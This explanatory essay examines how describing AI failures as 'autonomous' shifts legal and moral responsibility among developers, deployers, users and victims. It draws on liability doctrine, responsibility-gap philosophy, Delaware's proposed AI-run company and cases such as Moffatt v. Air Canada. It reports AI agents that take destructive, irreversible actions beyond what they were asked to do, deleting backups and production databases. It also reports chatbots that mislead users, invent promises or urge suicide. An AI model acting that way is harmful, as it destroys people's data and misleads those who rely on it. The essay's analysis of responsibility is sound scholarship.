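# How Attributing Errors to AI Autonomy Shifts Legal and Moral Responsibility

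## The parties to an AI failure and the legal words for fault

When an AI system causes harm, victims, companies, journalists and courts all make attributions, which are judgements that the harm came from a particular actor or cause. AI agents have made attribution harder. An agent is a program that takes a goal in plain language and carries out the steps itself, so the person who set the goal may never have chosen, or even seen, the step that caused the harm. A system has more autonomy the more it chooses its own means or goals without a person specifying them. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether that autonomy reduces the responsibility of the people and companies around the system, and the answer affects who is blamed and who pays.

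In a hypothetical case, a small architecture firm keeps its drawings on an office server and one backup copy on a rented cloud drive. When the drive fills up, the firm asks a freelance technician to deal with it. The technician gives an AI agent the password and types, "Free up some storage." The agent sorts the folders by size and the date they were last opened, then permanently deletes a very large one that nobody has opened in eleven months. The folder contained the backup. Six days later the office server fails, and the firm spends $100,000 redrawing its projects.

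The developer is the company that built and trained the AI model inside the agent. The deployer is the company that puts an AI system into use or offers it to others. Here, that is a software business that turned the model into a storage-cleaning product and sells subscriptions to it. Often one company is both developer and deployer. The technician who gave the instruction is the user, and the architecture firm is the victim. Real supply chains can be longer. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, also includes the businesses that gather training data, adapt a model to a narrow task, or write the software around it.

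People can agree on every fact in this story and still describe it differently. Someone who calls the deletion the agent's own decision starts with the fact that nobody asked for it. The technician named no folder and the deployer wrote no rule that singled this one out, so this account points to the agent rather than any human. Someone who calls it a careless instruction starts with the four words the technician typed and the technician's failure to look at what was on the drive, which points to the user. An engineer reading the log might start with the fact that the product could permanently erase a folder without asking anyone to confirm. In that account, a missing safeguard explains the loss and the deployer is at fault, perhaps along with the developer if the model had made similar mistakes in testing. These accounts are compatible, which is partly why arguments between their supporters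 continue without being resolved.

Amazon publicly disputed whether its AI tool was to blame for an outage. *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, an Engadget article, relays Financial Times reporting that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a cloud service in December 2025, and that the tool determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a role with the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. The Stack quoted the company calling it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", and also quoted a senior employee who had told the Financial Times that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". Amazon then introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which is how one would fix a missing safeguard. Amazon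 built the tool, ran it and employed the engineers, so its choice of description probably mattered more for its reputation than for its legal position. In the backup case, separate parties hold those roles, and the choice could decide who pays.

A closer match to the invented case came on April 24, 2026, when the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry labeled "AI generated", attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". PC Gamer reported that the founder, Jer Crane, complained of "systemic failures". The company had a 30-hour outage, though PC Gamer adds that the cloud provider's help led to a happy ending.

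### Cause, blame and liability

It's easy to slide from "X caused it" to "X is to blame" to "X should pay", and these are separate claims.

The usual test for cause is whether the harm would have happened but for the thing in question. By that test, the technician's instruction, the agent's deletion, the absence of a confirmation step, the firm's habit of keeping a single backup, and the dead server all caused the loss. The test is easy to meet, and nearly everyone involved contributed a cause.

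Moral blame depends on more than who caused the harm. Under the Path Model of Blame, from psychology, people also consider whether someone meant the harm and, if not, whether that person should have prevented it and could have. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned the model into yes-or-no questions for mock jurors. In one of its stories, which is close to the backup case, a restaurant owner tells an AI agent to fix a slow website, and the agent deletes a neighbouring shop's records from a server the two businesses share. According to the paper's answer key, the shop owner, the restaurant owner and the deployer all helped to cause the loss. None of them meant it, and all could have prevented it with reasonable effort, but only the shop owner, who had promised to manage the server properly, had an obligation to. Obligation is therefore the only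 factor that separates the parties in that story. In the architecture firm's case the obligation looks different, since the technician took on the job of sorting out the drive.

Legal liability means that a court can make someone pay. It can exist without blame, as when an employer who did nothing wrong pays for an employee's mistake. A deployer might also be to blame but not liable, if it was careless and had no legal duty towards the firm. The Law Commission points out that many harms between ordinary people already end with nobody liable.

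### The legal terms, applied to the backup

Negligence is the ordinary claim for carelessness. Open Casebook's *Negligence*, a chapter of an online law textbook, describes its core standard as simply "to behave reasonably", and Lawfare, a legal analysis site, notes that a victim must show the claim is more than 50 percent likely to be true. American states word the elements a little differently, but they come to roughly this:

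- **Duty.** The defendant must have owed the victim some care. The technician, working for the firm, clearly did. For the deployer, and for the developer one step further back, the Law Commission regards the duties as presently unclear.
- **Breach.** The defendant must have fallen short of reasonable care. For the technician that could mean letting an agent loose on a drive without checking its contents, and for the deployer, selling a tool that deletes without asking.
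- **Causation.** The loss must have depended on the breach. A defendant might argue that the server's failure was an intervening cause, an unconnected event that breaks the chain. That looks weak, because people keep backups precisely for the day a server fails.
- **Foreseeability.** A reasonable person in the defendant's place must have expected this kind of harm. "Kind" matters a lot there. The Law Commission explains that the exact mechanism need not be foreseeable, so the deployer need not have guessed that the agent would go by the date of last opening. It's enough that a cleaning tool might delete something valuable.
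- **Damage.** The firm must have lost something, here $100,000. Had the office server survived, the firm would have lost only a spare copy and would have had little to sue over.

The firm also has a contract with the technician, which may settle matters between them before the question of negligence arises. The firm has no contract with the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues expect the deployer and developer to divide responsibility mostly by contract.

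Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. The firm would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused its loss, and the deployer's careful testing would not be a defense. Nguyen and colleagues report that no American jurisdiction has enacted such a rule for AI products, while the European Union applies one to AI products released from December 9, 2026. The EU rule compensates individuals rather than companies, so it would not help an architecture firm.

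Vicarious liability is liability for somebody else's wrong. If the technician worked for an IT support company, that company would be liable for the careless instruction, because an employee's wrong "simply becomes the company's wrong", as Open Casebook puts it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises a legal statement on English law from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose views do not bind judges but have influenced them. The Taskforce reasons that a deployer cannot be vicariously liable for the agent's mistake, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable, and an AI tool is not a legal person. A company could still be vicariously liable for a human's negligent use of the tool.

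Comparative fault reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's own share. Suppose a jury puts 50% of the fault on the deployer, 30% on the technician and 20% on the firm for keeping one unlabelled backup. The firm can then recover at most $80,000. Some American states are harsher and bar a victim who reaches 50% or 51%, and under the old American rule of contributory negligence even 1% leaves the victim with nothing. (In England the same phrase, contributory negligence, names a partial defence that only reduces the award, so the term needs care.)

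Joint and several liability protects a plaintiff when a defendant can't pay. Suppose the technician has no money. If each defendant owes only its own share, the firm collects $50,000 from the deployer and loses the other $30,000. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the whole $80,000 from the deployer. Some states apply that rule only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault, so here moving one percentage point of fault from the technician to the deployer would gain the firm $30,000.

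### Who is left when the agent cannot pay

None of those percentages went to the agent. An AI system is not a legal person in England or the United States, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and it cannot pay. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts four states that have passed laws against AI personhood: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists AI with weather, plants and bodies of water among the things denied legal personhood. Some scholars have proposed giving advanced systems a limited legal status so that courts could hold them to account. For now, if a juror thinks the agent deserves 40% of the fault, that 40% falls on a person, a company or the victim.

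People respond to this in one of three ways. Some conclude that nobody is fully responsible, because the technician didn't choose the folder, the deployer didn't know the drive existed, and the developer was even further removed. Herbosch (2025) writes in *Liability for AI Agents* that the question whether developers and deployers should be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, is "frequently answered in the negative" by scholars who assume AI is uniquely disruptive. In court this becomes the autonomy defence, a defendant's argument that it is not liable because the AI system caused the harm on its own. The Law Commission recognises that a defendant might argue the system's unpredicted output was an intervening cause or that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. If the defence succeeds for everyone, there is a "liability gap". Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a learning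 machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for moral responsibility.

Others hold the company responsible because it designed and sold the product and could have added a confirmation step at little cost. But that may not include every company involved. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that the Taskforce thinks a business can't escape responsibility just because its chatbot gave false information, but that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms downstream. On that view, the storage company faces a much greater risk of liability than the developer.

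Some also blame the user. Only the technician could see both the drive and the tool, and one question to the client would have saved the drawings. A company that blames the user may raise the misuse defence, the argument that the harm came from a use of its product that it could not reasonably have foreseen. That defence seems unlikely to succeed in the backup case, because the product is meant for freeing up storage. The deployer would do better to argue that the technician was plainly careless.

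Much of the disagreement is about whether the harm was foreseeable, which depends on how specifically one describes it. Nobody foresaw that an agent would erase this folder because of its last-opened date, but anyone could foresee that a file-cleaning agent might erase something important. The Law Commission favours the broader description but worries that, because "unexpected outcomes are expected" with AI, every harm an autonomous system causes might count as foreseeable, however rare.

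Control is just as contested, because each party had a different part of it. The technician could have declined to run the agent but had no say in its design, while the deployer designed it but never saw the drive. Another question is how much checking a user owes when the product is sold as a way to avoid checking. Some of the dispute is about psychology, and experiments can test whether the word "autonomous" itself changes whom people blame, and whom they blame once they learn that the agent can't be held responsible.

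Even if the law leaves a gap, it may not need filling. The Law Commission says the crucial question is whether a gap is unsatisfactory given what liability is for. If lightning had destroyed both copies of the drawings, the firm would have had nobody to sue, and few people would call that a defect in the law. But a confirmation prompt would have stopped the agent's deletion, so anyone who sees no defect there either has to explain why the two losses should be treated alike.

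## The view that an autonomous system's errors belong to no one

For more than twenty years, philosophers have taken seriously the idea that no one is responsible for some of the errors autonomous systems make. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias asked who could fairly be held responsible for the mistakes of machines that learn. His examples were a Mars rover, an elevator, a program that looks for cancer cells and a robot pet. He concluded that for some of their mistakes, no one could.

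### Control, foresight and the missing manual

Matthias takes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza the idea that responsibility depends on control. To have control, a person must know the facts surrounding the action, be free to decide, and have alternatives to choose from.

The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. The operator accepts responsibility by switching the machine on, but if it does something other than what the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Somebody who uses a candle normally and burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

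No manual can fully describe how a machine will behave if it keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines an elevator that learns traffic patterns and adjusts itself to shorten waits. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since installation and that nobody could have predicted this particular wait. The elevator learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Even with a mathematical proof that it would eventually reach the shortest possible waits, it would still strand people while it learned.

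People can also lose control of a machine in other ways. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so engineers can test its behaviour but can't simply read its rules. An agent working on the internet or on Mars acts where its maker can't see it, so the maker may learn of a fault much later. Human supervision often doesn't help either, because the machine is too fast or has better information than the supervisor. The cancer program is meant for places without a senior pathologist, so having one check its results would defeat the purpose.

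In order, the argument goes like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what happens to it in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict it.
3. Human supervision can't make up for this, at least in the situations where the machines are most useful.
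4. For some harms, therefore, nobody had enough control, and blaming anyone would be unjust.

Matthias adds that society won't give these machines up, so he expects the gap to widen.

For most of the paper, Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his conclusion look broader than his argument can support. Control may well be a condition of fair blame, but vicarious and strict liability don't depend on it. Even if Matthias is right about blame, a legislature could make the elevator company pay for the missed meeting. He himself mentions insurance and taxation as ways society spreads the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

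The argument also fits AI agents less well than elevators. His best cases are machines that change themselves during use, whereas the developer of a language model usually trains it, fixes the weights, tests it and then releases the same model to everybody. The storage agent's error at the architecture firm came from how that model tends to treat old, very large folders, not from anything it learned there, and a developer could have tested for that tendency beforehand. The part of the argument that still applies is opacity, since no engineer can tell from the weights what the agent will do with a particular drive.

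### Surrendering soldiers and someone to punish

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signaled their surrender. A court could try a human pilot for this as a war crime, so Sparrow asks who could be held responsible instead. The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and as the system becomes more autonomous, its choices can less easily be attributed to them. He compares them to parents, whom we stop blaming once their children have left their care. The commander ordered the launch, but the order didn't determine what the machine would attack. The machine can't suffer, and Sparrow thinks it makes no sense to punish something that can't.

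Sparrow also believes that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. He therefore concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, whereas Matthias regards giving up learning machines as unrealistic. Sparrow considers the view that a commander who sends out such a weapon accepts the risk of a mistake, as commanders do with artillery that sometimes lands in the wrong place. He rejects this view for machines that really choose their own targets. Accepting a risk is a familiar basis for responsibility, though, so his reasons for rejecting it here are important later in this report.

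John Danaher's *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) focuses on punishment. When something terrible happens, people want to punish whoever did it, and many philosophers think they are right to. As robots cause more of the harm, people will look for a culprit and find a machine that can't deserve punishment and humans who didn't do enough wrong to deserve it. Danaher worries that the public will then pick a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law, though he notes that the gap might also help people who want criminal justice to be less retributive. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people look for a human to blame. In four studies, people assigned more responsibility to a worker whose teammate was an AI system than to one whose teammate was human.

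Danaher's gap is harder to close with money. If a robot kills someone, an insurer can pay the family but can't go to prison for the death, and the family may not think the payment is enough.

### What the critics reject

Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), argues against the idea that a machine's independence puts it beyond human control. He grants that a self-driving car is an agent of a sort, but it acts within a collaboration in which people chose the goal, watch over the car and can change or stop it. He thinks we should look for responsibility among those people. A carmaker that monitors its cars and updates their software has such a role, even when nobody is at the wheel. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly use the term "agentic tool" for a system with some operational autonomy whose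 objectives and limits still come from human design and use.

Nyholm's account works well for the deployer in the backup case, which chose what the product was for and could have changed it at any time. It works less well for supervision in the moment. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and a person supervising something that quick mostly finds out afterwards. Nyholm can answer that managing a system involves much more than watching it, including deciding what it may do without approval. I think that's right for companies, but it leaves the individual user with rather limited control.

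In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard rejects the assumption that responsibility is a single thing a person either has or lacks. He describes it as a flexible practice in which people ask each other for explanations, demand repairs, withdraw trust and insist on changes. Much of this is possible without anyone having had full control. In a 2022 article on responsibility gaps, Peter Königs argues that those who believe in such gaps haven't made clear when one arises or shown why it would be bad. He considers the fear of harmful consequences and the charge that a gap would break the rules of war, and finds neither convincing.

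Königs's question about harm has a decent answer when the loss is financial. If an insurer pays the architecture firm its $100,000, the absence of a guilty party does the firm little harm. But someone whose relative died may want an explanation or an admission of fault, which a payment does not provide.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) would say that these are separate problems. They dispute that there is one gap, and also that learning is its only source, since systems that never learn can cause gaps too. They distinguish four:

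- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved can't explain their own conduct to those it affected.
- **Public accountability:** officials can't explain a decision to the public or to the bodies that oversee them.
- **Active responsibility:** designers and users don't know, or don't feel, that preventing the harm is their job.

A fix for one responsibility gap may do nothing for another. A readable log of why the storage agent chose that folder would help the deployer explain itself to the firm, but it wouldn't make anyone culpable. Training the technician to check a drive first would address active responsibility, but it would come too late for this client. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are wary of any single technical or legal fix, and want designers to build the whole system of people and machines so that it stays under what they call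 meaningful human control.

Maximilian Kiener accepts much of what Matthias observed but denies that his conclusion follows. Kiener's 2025 article, subtitled *No Gap, but Abundance*, argues that when many people each have some control over an AI system, many of them are responsible for the harm, and the challenge is dealing with so many responsible people. The backup case seems to fit this account, because the difficulty there is dividing the loss among several parties. For the victim, this can still feel much like a responsibility gap, because each defendant can blame the others.

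### When people knew the system was unpredictable

If everyone involved knew the system would sometimes do things they could not predict and used it anyway, the weakest part of Matthias's argument is the claim that people must be able to foresee the machine's particular behaviour to be responsible for it.

A drunk driver can't control the car or foresee which pedestrian will step out. We blame the driver because of the earlier choice to drive. Fischer and Ravizza, whose idea of control Matthias borrows, trace responsibility in such cases back to a time when the person did have control. A company that knowingly releases an erratic agent has control at the moment of release. Negligence law works in a similar way, since it generally requires that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact accident.

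Matthias addresses the objection in his footnotes. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without proper warning of its dangers, but calls this "a different point". In another note he considers statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97% of elevators perform within 1% of their best, and dismisses it because it doesn't rule out an error. But people often make decisions based on statistical knowledge, and others hold them responsible for those decisions. A drug company that knows one patient in a thousand will have a stroke doesn't know which one. It still has to decide whether to sell the drug and whom to warn, and it can make either decision badly.

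A person's responsibility for a system's error depends on whether they knew, or should have known, that this sort of system might do this sort of damage. A vague warning that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't provide that knowledge. If it did, anyone who had ever clicked past one would be responsible for nearly any error. The people involved can also know different amounts. If the deployer had advertised its storage agent as safe for unattended use, the technician would have accepted very little of the risk and the deployer a good deal of it.

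The risk may also have been worth taking. A rural clinic with no pathologist might reasonably use the cancer program, knowing that some healthy patients will get a terrible false alarm. Matthias says of this example that society chooses a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. If that is true, nobody did anything wrong and nobody should be blamed. The patient's claim is then for support or compensation, as it would be after an ordinary medical side effect.

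Danaher's worry holds up better than Matthias's. People who accept a risk are responsible for taking it, but taking it can be a much less serious wrong than the harm that follows. In Sparrow's example, a commander who knew the aircraft sometimes misread a surrender could be reckless, and a court could perhaps punish that recklessness. A relative of the dead soldiers might still feel the punishment didn't match a massacre.

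### Making the system itself answer

If no human can fairly be held responsible, the law could hold the system itself responsible. On February 16, 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several ways of handling damage by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also listed a long-term option of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The same resolution put responsibility on humans for the time being, and in 2020 the Parliament took the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

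An electronic person needs money from some source to compensate anyone for damage. If the owner must pay into a fund or buy insurance, that requirement protects the victim, and it isn't obvious what the robot's new legal status adds.

In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected to making AI systems legal persons. They accepted that a legislature could do so, since the law already treats companies as persons, but they feared that people would keep what the machine earned and leave it to face the lawsuits. If the machine had few assets and a court could not deter it, people whose rights it violated could be left without a remedy. Air Canada tried something similar without a statute when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion.

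Interest in legal personhood for AI has revived, mostly among people who see legal status as a practical device. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) treats personhood as a governance tool and describes a pilot, still in development, that uses EU limited companies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) rests partly on the prediction that AI entities of the right kind "will respond rationally to legal incentives, like liability". If that is correct, it weakens Sparrow's point about suffering, at least where a penalty is meant to deter, because an agent that protects its budget could be deterred by the threat of losing it.

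Deciding which entity to penalise may be harder. The same paper opens with a scene from 2030 in which a phone's owner agrees to let an AI app speed up the internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which use a second company's model and a cluster of small open-source agents. If the router stops working, a court would need to know whether the defendant is one copy, all seventeen, or the whole group of systems involved.

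### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's plan avoids that problem by making a company liable and letting the agent run it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) set it out on July 14, 2026, in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay heads Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership that is developing the framework. They expect firms to run on AI agents whatever the law does, and want victims to have "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach".

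*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a 36-page draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly, dated June 2. Quinn (2026) reported on November 19, in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, that nobody had introduced it in the legislature. Spotlight Delaware (2026) expects that to happen in 2027. The bill would need a three-fifths vote in each house to pass. James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents in an October 26 letter. He warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

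Under the draft, an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, would have one owner, called the member, and an AI agent as its manager. The company could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, but the agent would own nothing. A state committee would admit companies to a 30-month trial and could shut them down. The agent would have to record every action it took, which would help a victim find out what happened.

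Under the draft, the owner would have to put enough cash into the company at the start. The company's assets would always have to exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash or something close to it. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, so the protection could be large or trivial. The company "may" buy insurance, but that clause concerns liability connected with being the owner, so it isn't aimed at people the company harms.

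Another clause addresses Matthias's problem almost directly. Courts would presume that the agent knew whatever it could derive from its training, and that it intended the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. The company could not easily argue that no one expected what its agent did, but the presumption doesn't extend to the owner.

The owner's protection is the part of the draft that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant would recognise. Its main author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the protection resembles that of any limited liability company, whose owners aren't automatically liable for its debts. TechSpot reports that the Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker thinks the protection is too generous and poorly justified. It has exceptions for fraud, for wilful lawbreaking, and for business that the owner knew or should have known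 fell outside the company's stated purpose. Lawbreaking counts as wilful even if the owner only should have known that the conduct was of a prohibited kind. Owners also remain liable for their own conduct, so a careless choice of agent might lead to a negligence claim against them.

How much a victim could collect is less clear than either side suggests. Suppose the storage business were an AIC with $40,000 in cash, no debts and a required minimum of $30,000, and its agent erased the architecture firm's backup. The firm wins a judgment for $100,000. If the owner is not liable for the company's debts, the firm gets at most $40,000. But the draft also requires the owner to add capital whenever the company falls short, and lets creditors enforce that duty. After the judgment, the company would need more than $130,000 in assets, so the owner would owe it over $90,000, enough to pay the firm in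 full. But another clause frees the owner from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which clause prevails, unless the legislature does so first.

The company must tell customers about the trial and the liability shield before doing business with them, and its customers can only be organisations, since the draft's definition of a counterparty leaves out individuals. An outsider whose data the agent deletes gets no such notice. Applicants must describe the risks to outsiders, but the draft exempts those records from public disclosure, so the people at risk might not be able to read them.

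## The view that a company answers for what its AI system does

Delaware's draft would let an AI agent run a company. A simpler view sets the agent aside and holds whoever put the system to work responsible for it, as a bakery is responsible for its delivery vans.

The argument for this view starts with the company's choices. In the backup case, the storage business decided to sell an agent, decided what the agent could do without approval, and could withdraw it at any time. It also kept the subscription money. Above all, it was best placed to prevent the next accident, because it could add a confirmation prompt to protect every customer's drive, while a technician's care protects only the drive being worked on.

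A company can also spread a loss that would ruin a single victim. Suppose the storage business has 20,000 subscribers, and ten times a year its agent erases something worth $100,000. Without compensation, each of the ten victims loses $100,000. If the business pays instead, the $1 million total comes to $50 a year per subscriber, and the business has a financial reason to add the prompt. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued along these lines in 1944, in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, and his reasoning later helped establish strict liability for defective products in the United States.

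This view doesn't require anyone at the company to have behaved badly, so it can hold even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame. It is less clear about which company should pay. The developer can correct the model for everyone, but the deployer chose how to use it and may be unable to change it.

### The employee and the tool

People who hold this view often compare the system to an employee. If a clerk at the storage business had deleted the backup by mistake, the business would have to pay, because the law holds the employer responsible for the clerk's fault. It seems odd that the business should owe less because it replaced the clerk with software.

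The comparison faces an obstacle in English law because, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, vicarious liability needs a second legal person. American law has a similar obstacle. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that American judges often follow, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program can't be an agent in the legal sense.

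Comparing AI systems to employees could also hurt victims. Employers generally don't pay for harm an employee causes entirely outside the job. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a California bill discussed below, raises the possibility that owners of a "rogue AI" will argue that it acted outside the scope of its duties. A deployer could make that argument if an agent told to free up storage began mining cryptocurrency.

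Calling the system a tool avoids this problem but creates another. A tool's owner is usually liable only for the owner's own carelessness, and its maker for defects, while an employer is liable for a clerk's carelessness even if it trained the clerk well.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, combined parts of both comparisons in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Much of the law makes liability depend on the defendant's state of mind. An American politician who sues for defamation, for example, must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. If a program has no state of mind, a company might escape liability by having a program do what its staff could not lawfully do.

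Ayres and Balkin propose that courts apply objective standards, which the law already has, instead of looking for the program's intentions. A court can presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions, ask whether it behaved with reasonable care, or impose strict liability. The program itself can't pay or be deterred, so in practice these standards bind the people and companies that design, deploy and use it. In their view, nobody should get a lighter duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one.

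Under the proposal, the deployer pays for the deleted backup if the court asks how a careful person doing the same cleanup would have behaved, because permanently deleting a huge folder without opening it would be careless. If the court instead asks whether the company took reasonable steps to reduce the risk, the deployer can offer its testing as evidence, and a better-prepared deployer might win. Ayres and Balkin leave room for both approaches, and a good deal of money depends on which one the court uses.

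A business with excellent clerks still pays for each of their careless mistakes, but it pays less often. The same would be true of a company whose agent makes a tenth as many mistakes as human cleaners, even if its mistakes are stranger. This answers a critic who might say it is unfair to compare such an agent to a human.

### Laundering a decision

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe a wrong they call agency laundering. Someone commits it by handing a task to a technology or procedure, then using that technology or procedure to avoid answering people who want an explanation when something goes wrong. Their examples include Facebook's automated advertising suggestions, Uber's interface for drivers, the algorithmic scoring of schoolteachers, and risk scores in criminal sentencing. A school district that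 penalises a teacher for a low score can blame the algorithm, even though the district chose it and decided how much the score would count.

Unlike in a responsibility gap, somebody is responsible here and has made that hard to see. This evasion is therefore a separate wrong from the harm, and a company could commit it even if it later paid the victim in full.

The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to California's governor in support of the bill, describes a researcher's complaint to a company called Glimpse AI that its chatbot had urged a user to commit suicide. According to the letter, the company called moderating such conversations "censorship" of its "AI's language and thoughts" and declined to act.

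A company can describe its system's behaviour without laundering responsibility. Engineers need to report that an agent chose which folder to delete by its last-opened date, because that is what happened and it helps them fix the product. The description becomes laundering when the company treats it as a full explanation and doesn't say why it released an agent that could delete things that way.

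### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case about a company and its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that involved less than a thousand Canadian dollars.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought a flight out for $794.98 and later a flight home for $845.38, and applied for the reduced rate on November 17. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still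 refused the refund.

Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt hadn't used the term. That claim has five parts:

1. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, which Rivers found in their relationship as service provider and consumer.
2. It made a statement that was untrue or misleading.
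3. It was careless in making it. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. The airline pointed to the correct page, but never explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

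He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. (The tribunal's own figures add up to damages of $670.88, so two slips of arithmetic seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

According to Rivers, the airline argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", chatbots included, and gave no reason. Taken literally, that argument would also have excused the airline for what human staff in its call centre told customers. Rivers wrote that "in effect" the airline was treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the website. Most retellings attribute the separate-entity claim to the airline. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), another analysis of the California bill, by the Senate Judiciary Committee, reproduces a BBC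 article that presents the phrase as the airline's own words, so legislators read about a bolder autonomy defence than anyone seems to have made.

The airline also told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that the decision contains so little about why the airline was negligent, since the airline might have described how it trained and tested the chatbot and argued that the mistake was not careless. He later added that, according to a legal magazine, the chatbot didn't use AI. If so, the case belongs with older ones about ordinary software, such as *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), in which an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed.

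*Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway* (2024), a law firm's commentary, considers a case in which the airline sues the chatbot's supplier for a share of the damages. Moffatt could then have sued the supplier too, but Ontario's courts had not decided whether a supplier owes a duty of care to its customers' customers, and nobody had much reason to litigate that question over $880.

A German court ruling in a more serious dispute has since supported Rivers's point about checking. In June 2026, the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, according to the security writer Bruce Schneier in *AI and Liability* (2026).

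### The Hangzhou chatbot's promise

A Chinese court dismissed a claim that looks similar. Song and Wu (2026) give the fullest account, in a newspaper report whose title translates as "China's first tort suit over a generative AI 'hallucination'". In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. It gave him false information about a campus, and when he objected, it maintained its answer and generated a promise of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the answer was wrong. After Liang showed it the university's own admissions page, it acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

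The court first held that the promise was not binding. An AI system has no legal personality, so it can't make a binding declaration of its own. The promise was not the company's declaration either, because the company had not used the model to set or convey any such offer. The court added that a user could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise, and that the company had never indicated it would be bound by what its model generated.

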